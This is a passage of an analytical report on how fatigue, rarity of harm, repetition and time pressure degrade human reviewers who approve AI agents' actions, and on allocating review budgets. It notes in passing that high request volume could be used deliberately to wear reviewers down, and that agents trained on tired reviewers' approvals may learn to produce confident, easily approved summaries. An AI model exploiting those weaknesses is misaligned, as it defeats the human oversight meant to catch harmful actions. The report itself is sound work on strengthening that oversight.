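| More reluctant to object | 43% | 0.5% | 2.4 | 1.4 | $2.40 |
| Worse at discriminating | 43% | 12% | 1.0 | 0.7 | −$0.90 |

The reluctant reviewer and the undiscriminating one catch the same share of harmful refunds, so a company that measured catch rates alone would not see that only the reluctant one is still worth having.

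The main effect of making targets rare is that people become more reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition where 1–30% of images contained a target and one where 40–60% did. When targets were rare, the criterion, meaning how much evidence people needed before reporting a target, was 1.8 standard deviations higher. Their ability to tell images with targets from those without differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which is compatible with no difference. The shift in criterion was not reliably smaller for professionals, such as radiologists and baggage screeners, than for novices.

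The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. Most of the studies set prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few tested prevalence below 1%, which is what the example company would face if it reviewed decisions as they arrived.

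The shift was much larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, the opposite happens, and people start counting milder cases as targets as real ones become scarce. Judging whether a permission grant is appropriate seems closer to classification than to image search, so reviewers who never learn how their decisions turned out might reject more sound requests as bad ones become rare. But a developer who approves a command and sees it run without trouble does get a kind of feedback each time, which may push them towards approving. The 30% miss rate therefore can't be applied directly to agent review.

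Catch rates also vary widely from person to person. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Students who searched longer before giving up tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Peltier and Becker also cite an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. The example company has only three reviewers, so their average catch rate could be far from any one reviewer's rate.

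### Repeated alerts

Computer alerts interrupt doctors much as permission prompts interrupt developers, and both are usually about something harmless. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records included 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

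Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each reminder for every additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance fell by another 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also didn't decline over the following months, as it should have if clinicians simply responded less to an alert as they got used to it. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find such a decline, with responses to one alert falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

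This suggests that the problem is repetition and crowding rather than total workload. But annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was on a particular day, and clinicians who get many reminders per visit tend to have sicker patients, whose care may leave less time for reminders. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what we would expect if crowding were the problem.

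Whether a clinician accepts an alert doesn't show whether the decision was right. A clinician who dismisses the third identical reminder about a vaccine the patient has refused is deciding sensibly. The danger for agent review is that the same habit carries over to a request that looks like the previous fifty but is different. Ancker and colleagues couldn't test for that because they had no way to judge more than a million alerts individually. Anthropic's test comes closer because its dangerous command arrived in the same kind of prompt as the harmless ones.

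### Less time for each case

The best evidence on the effect of review time comes from the US patent office. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) covers more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cuts an examiner's time per application by 10–15%, and supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a field. Frakes and Wasserman could therefore follow the same examiner across promotions and separate the effect of less time from that of more experience.

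When patent examiners' time per application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to prepare. The extra patents seem to have been worse, since the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application, were less likely to grant patents for the same inventions.

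Reviewers who run out of time err toward the default outcome. An examiner must grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it, so one who runs out of time grants it. Most agent decisions have the same default, since the action proceeds if the reviewer finds nothing wrong. The size of the effect won't carry over from patents to agent decisions, because an examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application and the example company's reviewers spend three minutes on a refund.

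Frakes and Wasserman (2020) later found, in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, that more time also helps examiners reviewing drug patents. After a promotion, the share of an examiner's "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage, that the European office also allowed fell by about ten percentage points. That share rose when the US office gave every examiner two more hours per application in 2010. Promotions had no such effect on patents for the active ingredient itself, which are easier to check. For agent review, this suggests that shortening a review does the most damage when the reviewer has to search for the problem, as with a production change, and the least when the relevant facts are on the screen.

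Radiologists' shifts give weaker evidence, because radiologists on busy shifts are more tired as well as having less time per scan. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, found 643 errors in more than 250,000 brain and spine scans at one US hospital. The error rate was 1.34 per 1,000 scans on shifts of 19 or fewer scans and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. The second rate is 2.3 times the first, although the paper mistakenly calls it 226% higher. They chose the boundaries between groups that best separated high error rates from low ones, which tends to exaggerate the difference. They also had no measure of how difficult the scans were, and their quality checks found only a fraction of the errors.

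A much larger study seems to support them but doesn't. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* covers 2.9 million examinations at a company that reads scans remotely. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. But a longer list gives more chances for an error even if each reading is equally reliable. If the error rate per scan were constant, the average size of a shift with an error would be roughly:

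average + variance / average = 67.6 + 60.24² / 67.6 = 121

The observed figure is almost exactly what we would expect if volume had no effect. The study also found that errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift, which is better evidence of tiredness but has little relevance to reviewers who spend 300 minutes a day on the task.

Night work also suggests that a lighter load can offset tiredness. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites major error rates of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for MRI and scans of blood vessels. However, *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes an emergency department where seniors corrected reports no more often at night than by day. Its radiologists had fewer reports at night (20 an hour, compared with 26 by day) and had to rest before each night shift.

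When reviewers choose how long to spend on a case, the time they take is a poor guide to how careful they are. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* describes research that linked errors to busier shifts and to longer reading times. Reading times were probably longer because difficult scans take more time and also cause more mistakes. A company that compared its own quick reviews with its slow ones could easily conclude, wrongly, that extra time causes errors. It needs to vary the time allowed for similar cases, as promotions did for patent examiners.

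### Reviewing code that AI has written

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company as AI-written code changes grew to about 90% of its total. The number of pull requests (code changes proposed for a colleague to review) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each roughly doubled. Yet the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, which suggests that a smaller share of changes got a substantive response.

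The share of changes that reviewers eventually accepted barely changed. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same person in the same month. Some of the overload therefore caused delays, which patent examiners can't allow because they have quotas to meet. It is unclear whether more errors got through, because the study's rough measures of quality didn't worsen but don't cover defects or outages.

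*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI research projects, where human comments per thousand lines of changed code fell for every kind of contributor, including those with no detected use of AI. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from people who submitted very large numbers of them. The drop in comments may mean that reviewers paid less attention, but it could also reflect cleaner code or more automated review.

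*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, with between 638 and 905 answers per question. Of those who answered, 34% reported spending extra time on poorly explained changes about half the time or more, and 27% reported the same for subtly incorrect code. Developers also linked the volume of changes to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews. These are self-reports, not measured catch rates, but they suggest that if agents produce changes that take longer to understand, a reviewer with the same minutes per change effectively has less time than before.

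### Why the testers and the mammography readers differ

The studies vary different things, so they bear on different causes.

| Evidence | What varied | Causes it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Software testers | Prompts already answered | Tiredness, habit, apparent rarity and haste, all mixed together |
| Mammography readers | Cases since the last break | Tiredness, with prevalence roughly constant |
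| Laboratory searches | Share of images with a target | Rarity |
| Primary-care clinicians | Reminders per visit and share repeated | Habit and time per reminder |
| Patent examiners | Hours per application | Time per case |
| Neuroradiologists | Scans per shift | Tiredness and time per case |

The mammography results make tiredness an unlikely explanation for a fall as steep as the testers', unless reviewing 50 prompts is much more tiring than reading 200 mammograms. Habit is a more likely explanation. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has approved dozens of similar requests without any bad result, and has also learned that dangerous requests are rare. Anthropic's test can't separate the effects of the two.

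Mammography readers also face rare targets, with cancer in about 1% of women, and their falling recall rate looks like a criterion moving towards "nothing there", as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest. The shift did little harm because the readers started out cautious, recalling more than four healthy women for every one with cancer, so the cases they stopped recalling were mostly those with the faintest signs. A reviewer who already lets most things through doesn't have this margin of caution to give up.

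The working conditions also differ. The readers' job is to find cancer, and they choose when to take breaks and how long to look. Each must read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year. The testers were being paid to code, and each prompt interrupted that work. Control over pace seems to matter. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose vigilance showed little sign of declining over time when bags came at a low or medium rate, but did decline when the rate was high.

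Motivation may matter as much. Kunar and colleagues had students with no medical training look for cancers in mammograms. Those who first read about the medical importance of the task missed fewer. Telling participants, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of cancers also reduced misses, but it raised false alarms, so it seems to have made them more willing to report a cancer rather than better at finding one. Signing a pledge to do their best didn't help. Each group had only 20 people, and professional reviewers presumably already know that their work matters.

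The example company's reviewers would fall in between. Reviewing is their job, and they could set their own pace, but much of what they see would resemble permission prompts more than mammograms. The literature therefore doesn't support assuming a catch rate of 70%, and the company has to test that assumption. Using 13.6% for trained reviewers who do nothing else would also be a mistake.

### Losing the skill to review

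These effects occur within a session or from one shift to the next. Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is also a slower one, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who stop doing a task gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge whether an agent has done it well, and that newcomers may never acquire it. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" that automation leaves operators to handle the rare and difficult failures while taking away the practice that would prepare them.

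Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers supervising coding agents took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early EEG research in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and accounts from users of coding agents who describe losing concentration and becoming distant from the code they are supposed to check.

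This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Shortcuts aren't proof of lost skill, since an expert may use them to save time, and brain activity while writing an essay is a very different measure from the share of errors a reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This explains why supervising agents is harder, but it isn't evidence that people get worse at it. A stronger test would follow reviewers for a year and compare those who still do the underlying work with those who only approve it.

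If they are right, the agents could get worse too. Developers often train models on human approval, so tired or unskilled reviewers who approve whatever sounds confident would teach agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. Rest breaks and shorter queues wouldn't restore the reviewers' missing knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations plant known errors to find out when someone's judgement has slipped. To follow this advice, the example company would need its reviewers to make some production changes themselves, in time taken from the 900 minutes or paid for separately.

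## Setting how many decisions each reviewer is sent

The value of a review depends on the catch rate, and if volume wears reviewers down, the catch rate depends on how many decisions the company sends them. Each escalation may then weaken the reviews that come after it, an effect the earlier formula left out.

### A reviewer who wears out

Turan models this with a simple curve. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is their capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches a floor of 20%:

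reliability at review n = the larger of 20% and 100% − 2 points × (n − C), once n is above C

With a capacity of 50, reliability is 80% at the 60th review and reaches the floor at the 90th.

Turan applied the curve to the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier and counted 83 of them as dangerous because they needed approval or blocking. A language model scored most of the actions for risk, simple rules scored the clear cases, and every action that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Dangerous actions run without review if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, the reviewer tires from seeing too many actions and approves dangerous ones anyway.

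| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation with an assumed curve and no human reviewers. Turan says the result follows directly from assuming a reviewer who tires. The levels mean little for ordinary work, and 72% is not a suitable target, because two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, compared with fewer than 1% at the example company. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes another simulation, in which each approval prompt makes the next approval more likely. The ranking of approval policies in that simulation changed with the assumed strength of fatigue.

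### Can more review make a system less safe?

It can, but only under conditions that Turan's summary doesn't spell out. Suppose that fatigue depends only on the reviews a person has already done. Write r(n) for the catch rate at the nth review and h(n) for the expected harm of the case reviewed there. Then:

harm prevented = r(1) × h(1) + r(2) × h(2) + … + r(n) × h(n)

One more review at the end adds r(n + 1) × h(n + 1), which can't be negative. It doesn't change the earlier terms, because fatigue from a later review can't affect reviews already finished. So if reviewers take the most dangerous cases first and any extra cases go last, extra review never reduces the harm prevented within a session. This holds even if the ranking is poor, though a poor ranking prevents less harm overall.

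Reviewing the cases with the highest expected harm first is also the best order if the catch rate never rises as a reviewer works through the cases. If a less harmful case comes just before a more harmful one, swapping them changes the harm prevented by (r(n) − r(n + 1)) × (the difference in expected harm), where r(n) is the catch rate on the nth case. This change is never negative.

Turan's result therefore depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer with a capacity of 50 saw all 125 actions with the 83 dangerous ones first, the formula puts the share let through at 14%, lower than the 22% at Turan's best threshold. No real screening model would rank the actions that well. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the formula gives 36%, close to Turan's 39%, so the simulated reviewer presumably saw the actions in an order that had little to do with danger.

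With the example company's figures, the order can matter a lot. Suppose one reviewer has a capacity of 25 and could spend the day on 50 refunds with an expected harm of $10 each and 50 workspace edits with an expected harm of $0.10 each. At three minutes per review, all 100 would take the reviewer's full 300 minutes.

| What the reviewer sees | Harm prevented |
|---|---:|
| 50 refunds only | $435 |
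| 50 refunds, then 50 edits | $436 |
| All 100 in random order | $281 |
| 50 edits, then 50 refunds | $125 |

Adding the edits in random order loses about a third of the benefit. Adding them at the end takes 150 minutes of work and gains $1.21.

Extra reviews can be safe but not worth doing. In the earlier example, refund reviews broke even at a catch rate of 26%, and this reviewer's rate falls to 26% at the 62nd review. Refund reviews after that would still prevent some harm, but less than they cost in time and wrongly stopped refunds. Reviewing a production change, however, prevents $60 of harm on average even at the 20% floor, and costs about $33, assuming the same 3% false-rejection rate. A single cap on all reviews would therefore be too simple, because it may still be worth sending the most serious cases to a tired reviewer.

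### What brings the effect back

The derivation assumes that the company can sort the whole day's cases before anyone starts, but agents propose actions all day, and many can't wait. Suppose the reviewer above checks one workspace edit before the 50 refunds. The edit review prevents $0.10 of harm, but it moves every refund back one place, which reduces the total harm prevented by the refund reviews by $5.20. When cases arrive throughout the day, a case is worth reviewing only if the review prevents more harm than it loses by delaying later ones. Cases that can wait, such as edits that are easy to undo, belong at the end of the day.

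Fatigue may also carry over from one day to the next. If those 50 extra edits cut the reviewer's capacity the following day from 25 to 15, the next 50 refund reviews would prevent $374 of harm instead of $435. The company would lose $61 to gain $1.21, and sorting each day's cases would not prevent that loss.

Some evidence points to a lasting change. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, though size is a crude measure of difficulty. This looks like habit, which is how the paper interprets it, but reviewers may also have learned which agent changes they could trust.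 It's hard to tell justified trust from carelessness without a count of the faults they missed.

Adding harmless cases can also lead reviewers to miss more harm, because people object less readily when harm is rare. In the refund example, adding 50 edits lowers the share of harmful cases from 2% to 1.25%. Reviewing the refunds first protects only partly against this, since reviewers presumably form their expectations over many days. Even a drop in the average catch rate on refunds from 87.0% to 86.7% would cancel the whole gain from reviewing the edits.

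Turan also warns that someone could deliberately exploit high volume to wear reviewers down.

### Training a system to allow for fatigue

A company could train software to decide which cases it handles and which it passes to a person, an approach called learning to defer. Most such methods treat the person's accuracy as fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduced FALCON, a method that lets accuracy change with workload.

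FALCON's simulated reviewers warm up before they tire. If x is the number of cases a reviewer has handled in the session, then:

before the peak: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (x / x_peak)²

after the peak: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (x − x_mid)))

Here x_peak is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, k sets how steeply it then falls, and x_mid is the number at which accuracy is halfway between its peak and its floor. One of their example curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and has a floor of 70%. In a session of 200 cases, it would peak at the 10th and fall to 85% by the 75th. Warming up slightly changes the best order. The worst cases should go where the catch rate is highest, so this reviewer should start with a few routine cases.

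FALCON assigns each case to the person or the AI based on the case itself and the number of cases the person has already handled. Training rewards every correct final answer over the whole session, whether it comes from the person or the AI. FALCON can therefore learn to send a case to the AI now to keep the person fresh for a harder one later.

Without limits, the system might send the person almost everything or almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a lower and an upper limit on the person's share of the work. During training, a penalty on passing cases to the person grows while the share is above the upper limit, and an opposite penalty grows while it is below the lower one. Limits of 55% and 65%, for example, lead to a share of about 60%. These limits apply to the average over sessions, so a company would still need a hard cap to avoid overloading a reviewer on a given day.

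FALCON scored higher than every alternative on all four sets of images used to test it. Each score was a method's accuracy averaged over every division of work between the AI and the person. On Cifar100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best alternative scored 71.0. On the other three sets, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Its lead depended on how fast the simulated reviewers tired. When the methods were trained on the same fatigue pattern used in the test, FALCON led by 0.8 points with reviewers who stayed accurate, and by 5.0 points with reviewers whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases.

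All the reviewers in these tests were simulated. In one test, Zhang and colleagues simulated readers of colon-tissue images but took the fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The much larger English study found no significant fall over 200 mammograms. The benchmark doesn't show whether real reviewers tire this steeply, but it is good evidence that allowing for steep fatigue helps if they do.

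Applying FALCON to agent decisions would require at least two changes. First, the reward should be the loss avoided rather than accuracy, because harm is so rare at the example company that a system that approved everything would be right more than 99% of the time. Second, workload might be better measured in minutes than in cases. FALCON counts every case as equally tiring, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, and a 15-minute permission grant probably tires a reviewer more than a three-minute refund.

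### Caps on the number of cases

Medical laboratories have had workload caps for decades. Under US federal rules (eCFR), a person screening cell samples for signs of cancer may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread those 100 over at least eight hours, which allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The cap is proportionally lower for people who spend less of the day on slides, so someone screening for 300 minutes, the same review time as the example company's reviewers, could examine 62.

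Cytology screening limits vary. New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) has proposed a cap of 80 gynaecological slides. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that US regulators allowed 200 slides a day with one machine that assists the screener and 170 with another. The differences are partly due to the machines, and none of the figures shows where a person reviewing agent decisions would start to fail.

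The federal method for setting each screener's limit is more useful than the 100-slide limit itself. A supervisor sets a maximum for each screener, based partly on rechecking 10% of the slides the screener passed as negative, and reassesses it at least every six months. The 100-slide limit "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". That warning also matters for agent review, because a manager under pressure could easily turn a safety cap into a quota.

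Rechecking alone would be too slow for the example company. If its reviewers catch 70% of harmful decisions, they wrongly approve about one of the 120 high-stakes decisions they see each day. Rechecking 10% of approvals would find about one of these mistakes every ten working days, even if the second reviewer never missed any.

The company's reviewers may run out of time before they reach a cap on cases. Permission grants and production changes take so long to check that the 120 decisions come to only 40 per reviewer. If the same reviewers worked only on refunds, each would see 100 a day. A cap is most useful when the cases are short and alike, which is also when reviewers seem most likely to approve by habit.

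### Breaks and rotation

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), European baggage screeners normally have to stop after 20 minutes of continuous image review and do something else for at least 10 minutes. The rule applies only when the flow of images is uninterrupted. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation but not the break rule.

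The 20-minute limit probably came from older laboratory work on vigilance rather than from research on baggage screening, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. In their study, the one of 22 screeners mentioned earlier, detection declined over time only at a high pace. For four months, those 22 could work for up to 60 minutes at a time and stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Software inserted fictional threats into the X-ray images, so the researchers knew what each screener should have caught.

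The two groups caught nearly the same share of threats, 85.5% in the longer sessions and 85.7% in the shorter ones. An earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues cite also found a decline only at a high pace. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

This is fairly good evidence against a strict 20-minute limit, but weaker evidence for a full hour, because the average longer session lasted only 35 minutes. The order-of-review argument would fail if people who expected a long session hurried from the start. The near-equal averages show no sign of that, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

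The evidence doesn't clearly favour imposed breaks over self-chosen ones. In the simulated screening task in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners who took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes performed no better over an hour than those who worked straight through, though they felt less distress. In another experiment that Buser and colleagues cite, performance did not differ between novices given fixed breaks of five or ten minutes and those who could stop when they liked. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of shift planning, calls much of the evidence on breaks contradictory and suggests that differences between kinds of work may explain this.

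Breaks may affect how willing people are to object. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that mammography readers' recall rate fell as they worked, and that a break partly reversed the decline. After a break of 20 minutes or more, the rate was about 4.7%, compared with 5.0% at the start of a working day. They recommend long, uninterrupted sessions with breaks that readers choose, because the lost recalls were mostly false alarms. But a reviewer who already approves too much might benefit from a break.

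The example company should probably let reviewers choose their breaks and focus on keeping the pace down. The screeners Buser and colleagues studied most often suggested sessions of around 30 minutes, which is a reasonable starting point. Differences between screeners explained over five times as much of the variation in catch rates as time, pace, date and time of day combined, so personal limits make more sense than one schedule for everybody.

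Rotation is harder to judge, because the airport trial can't show whether changing work helped as much as rest. When a session ended, screeners either took a break or moved to another position at the checkpoint. Moving a reviewer from refunds to production changes would at least break up a run of similar requests, but moving them to a long run of workspace edits might make their reviewing worse by getting them used to approving.

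### A minimum time per case

The findings on pace and on patent examiners suggest that reviewers need enough time for each case. They don't show that locking the approval button until a timer runs out would help. A reviewer could read something else while waiting. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers came to take several times as long to respond while commenting less, so a longer delay doesn't necessarily mean closer attention.

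The cytology rule avoids this problem by limiting the total number of slides in a working day and letting the screener decide which ones need longer. The company could do the same by sending each reviewer no more decisions than they have time to review. If refunds take three minutes on average, 100 would fill the day, and a manager who sent 150 would cut the average review to two minutes, whatever the written procedure required.

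### Fitting a curve to your own reviewers

All of these choices depend on a curve that nobody seems to have measured for people reviewing agent decisions full-time. A company can estimate its own by hiding known harmful cases among the real ones (the practicalities come under testing) and recording where in the session each one appeared. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' analysis offers a good model:

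1. Decide how long a pause counts as a break between sessions, then repeat the analysis with other lengths. They tried lengths from 10 minutes to eight hours.
2. Place the known cases at random positions, and give the same case early to some reviewers and late to others, so that difficulty doesn't get mixed up with position.
3. Fit a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of a catch equal the reviewer's own starting level, plus b times the position in the session, plus an adjustment for the kind of case. If b is negative, the catch rate falls as the session goes on. Allow for a bend if the data show one.
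4. Repeat the fit using only sessions that reached a given length, so that the same people supply the early and late positions.
5. Fit the false-rejection rate in the same way, using sound cases, to see whether reviewers are getting worse at telling cases apart or just objecting less.

The fitted curve can then replace Turan's in the calculations above.

The number of known cases depends on the size of the fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting one as large as that among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed at each end of the session is:

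(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.17 − 0.05)² ≈ 103

The test needs 206 known harmful cases in total. If each of the company's three reviewers saw one early and one late every day, it would take 35 working days. But adding six harmful cases a day to 120 high-stakes decisions would raise prevalence from 2.7% to 7.3%, which might itself make reviewers more alert. Adding three a day would affect the result less but take 69 working days. Detecting a smaller fall in the catch rate would take far more cases. For example, telling a rate of 70% from one of 60% would take about 350 cases early in the day and 350 late.

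The company also can't learn how well reviewers perform at the 80th review if nobody does more than 40 in a day. It would need some longer sessions, perhaps made up of refunds. Even then, a curve fitted within sessions wouldn't show fatigue that carries over to the next day. To detect that, the company could assign heavy and light days at random and compare how many known cases each reviewer catches the following morning.

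## Choosing which decisions to review

The example company has to choose which decisions get its 900 minutes of review a day. Write v for the harm that a review avoids on average, m for the minutes it takes, and x for the company's choice, which is 1 if it reviews the decision and 0 if it doesn't. The company wants to make this sum as large as possible:

v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃ + …

while keeping within the budget:

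m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃ + … ≤ 900

This is the knapsack problem, named for the task of packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited size. For a decision that the company would otherwise allow, v is the catch rate times the expected harm. The calculations below ignore wrongful rejections except where noted, and assume that the catch rate stays the same all day.

### Value per minute

The usual rule is to divide the value of each review by the minutes it takes, sort the decisions from highest to lowest, and review them in that order until the budgeted time runs out. This leaves no gain from moving time from a reviewed case to an unreviewed one. If a plan instead spent a minute on a case worth $10 a minute while a case worth $30 a minute went unreviewed, moving that minute would gain $20.

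The argument has one gap, because half a review may be worth nothing. If only whole reviews count, the rule can leave a few minutes unused at the end. The total harm avoided can then fall short of the best possible, but by less than the value of the first case that didn't fit. This shortfall hardly matters when cases take 3 to 15 minutes and the budget is 900 minutes, but it can matter to a reviewer with 15 minutes left. Suppose the reviewer could do a 6-minute review worth $210 or a 15-minute review worth $450. Under the rule, the reviewer does the shorter one because it is worth $35 a minute rather than $30, and the 9 minutes left are too few for the other.

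At a 70% catch rate, the running example comes out like this:

| Class of decision | Value of one review | Value per minute | Reviewed a day | Minutes used | Harm avoided a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permission grants | $1,400 | $93.33 | 20 of 20 | 300 | $28,000 |
| Production changes | $210 | $35.00 | 100 of 180 | 600 | $21,000 |
| Refunds | $7 | $2.33 | 0 of 800 | 0 | $0 |
| Customer emails | $1.40 | $0.47 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 | $0 |
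| Workspace edits | $0.07 | $0.02 | 0 of 7,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Total | | | 120 of 10,000 | 900 | $49,000 |

Choosing at random would avoid about $2,200 in harm a day. Ranking by the probability of harm alone would avoid $31,500. Production changes have the highest probability, and reviewing 150 of them would use up the day's review time, so the company would never review permission grants, the most valuable decisions to review.

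Ranking by expected harm, without dividing by minutes, happens to give the same answer as the full rule here. It wouldn't if the company also had database migrations with an expected harm of $600 each that took 30 minutes to check. Reviewing one would avoid $420 of expected harm, twice as much as reviewing a production change, but the same half hour would cover five production changes and avoid $1,050.

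### The price of a minute

The last minutes in the plan go to production changes, where one more minute of review would avoid another $35 of harm. This $35 is the shadow price of review time, the harm an extra minute would avoid when the company already makes the best use of its budget. The company should review decisions where each minute avoids more than $35 of harm and skip those where it avoids less.

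The company can also use the shadow price to decide when to hire. At $35 a minute, an hour of review avoids $2,100 of harm and costs $35 in wages. A fourth reviewer working 300 minutes a day would check 50 more production changes and avoid another $10,500 of harm. Reviewing every grant and production change takes 1,380 minutes a day. Beyond that, reviewers would move on to refunds, and the shadow price would fall to $2.33 a minute, or $140 an hour, which is still more than the wage. Reviewing all the refunds as well brings the total to 3,780 minutes. The next hour would go to emails and avoid only $28 of harm, which is less than the wage. These figures justify having 12 or 13 reviewers in total, if the company can find people who catch 70% of errors.

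The price also gives each class its own bar. A review is worth the price if the probability of harm is at least:

bar = shadow price × minutes / (catch rate × loss)

| Class of decision | Average share harmful | Share at which a review is worth $35 a minute |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permission grants | 1% | 0.4% |
| Production changes | 3% | 3% |
| Refunds | 2% | 30% |
| Customer emails | 1% | 75% |
| Workspace edits | 0.5% | Never |

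No refund is worth reviewing at this price. The company should refuse a refund outright if it has a 30% chance of being harmful. Even when approving and refusing look about equally good, a perfect review is worth only about $28, or $9.40 per minute of review.

### A lower catch rate, and better scores

At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the same 120 decisions would be the best ones to review, because a uniform catch rate multiplies every value by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. The harm avoided would fall from $49,000 to $9,520 a day, and the shadow price to $6.80 a minute. Wrongful rejections matter much more at this lower catch rate. If reviewers wrongly stop 3% of sound production changes, each worth $1,000, the value of reviewing one drops from $40.80 to about $11.70.

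Catch rates that differ between classes change which decisions to review. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of harmful production changes but only 13.6% of harmful grants, perhaps because the problem with a grant is rarely visible in the request. Reviewing grants would then avoid $18 of expected harm per minute, and the best plan would be to review 150 production changes and no grants. That plan would avoid $31,500 of expected harm, compared with $26,400 under the original plan. Grants belong in the plan only if reviewers catch at least 26% of the harmful ones. A company below that figure would need another safeguard for grants, which would still carry $40,000 of expected harm a day.

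So far we have assumed that every production change has the same 3% chance of being harmful. Suppose a scoring model can separate the 180 changes into 60 with a 7% chance and 120 with a 1% chance. The average is still 3%, but reviewing a riskier change is worth about $82 a minute and reviewing one of the others about $12. The best plan covers the 20 grants, all 60 riskier changes and 40 of the others. It avoids $60,200 a day, which is 23% more than before, with no extra review time.

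Better scores for refunds might show which refunds to refuse, but they wouldn't change which decisions are reviewed, since no refund can reach the threshold for review. Better scores improve the choice of reviews only if they move some decisions across that threshold, so the company should improve its scores for production changes first. It should also expect some reviews to be less valuable than predicted, because the top of any ranking includes a disproportionate number of cases whose value the model has overestimated.

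### When reviewers may be absent

On a day when all three reviewers turn up, it makes no difference to the total whether they start with grants or production changes (leaving fatigue aside). But the company may not know in the morning how much review it will get. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A New Perspective on Classification*, turn this uncertainty into a falling chance that anyone reaches each place in the ranking. If W is the number of cases the team will manage, then:

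chance of reaching rank i = probability that W is at least i

expected value of a ranking = sum over ranks of (chance of reaching rank i) × (value of the case at rank i)

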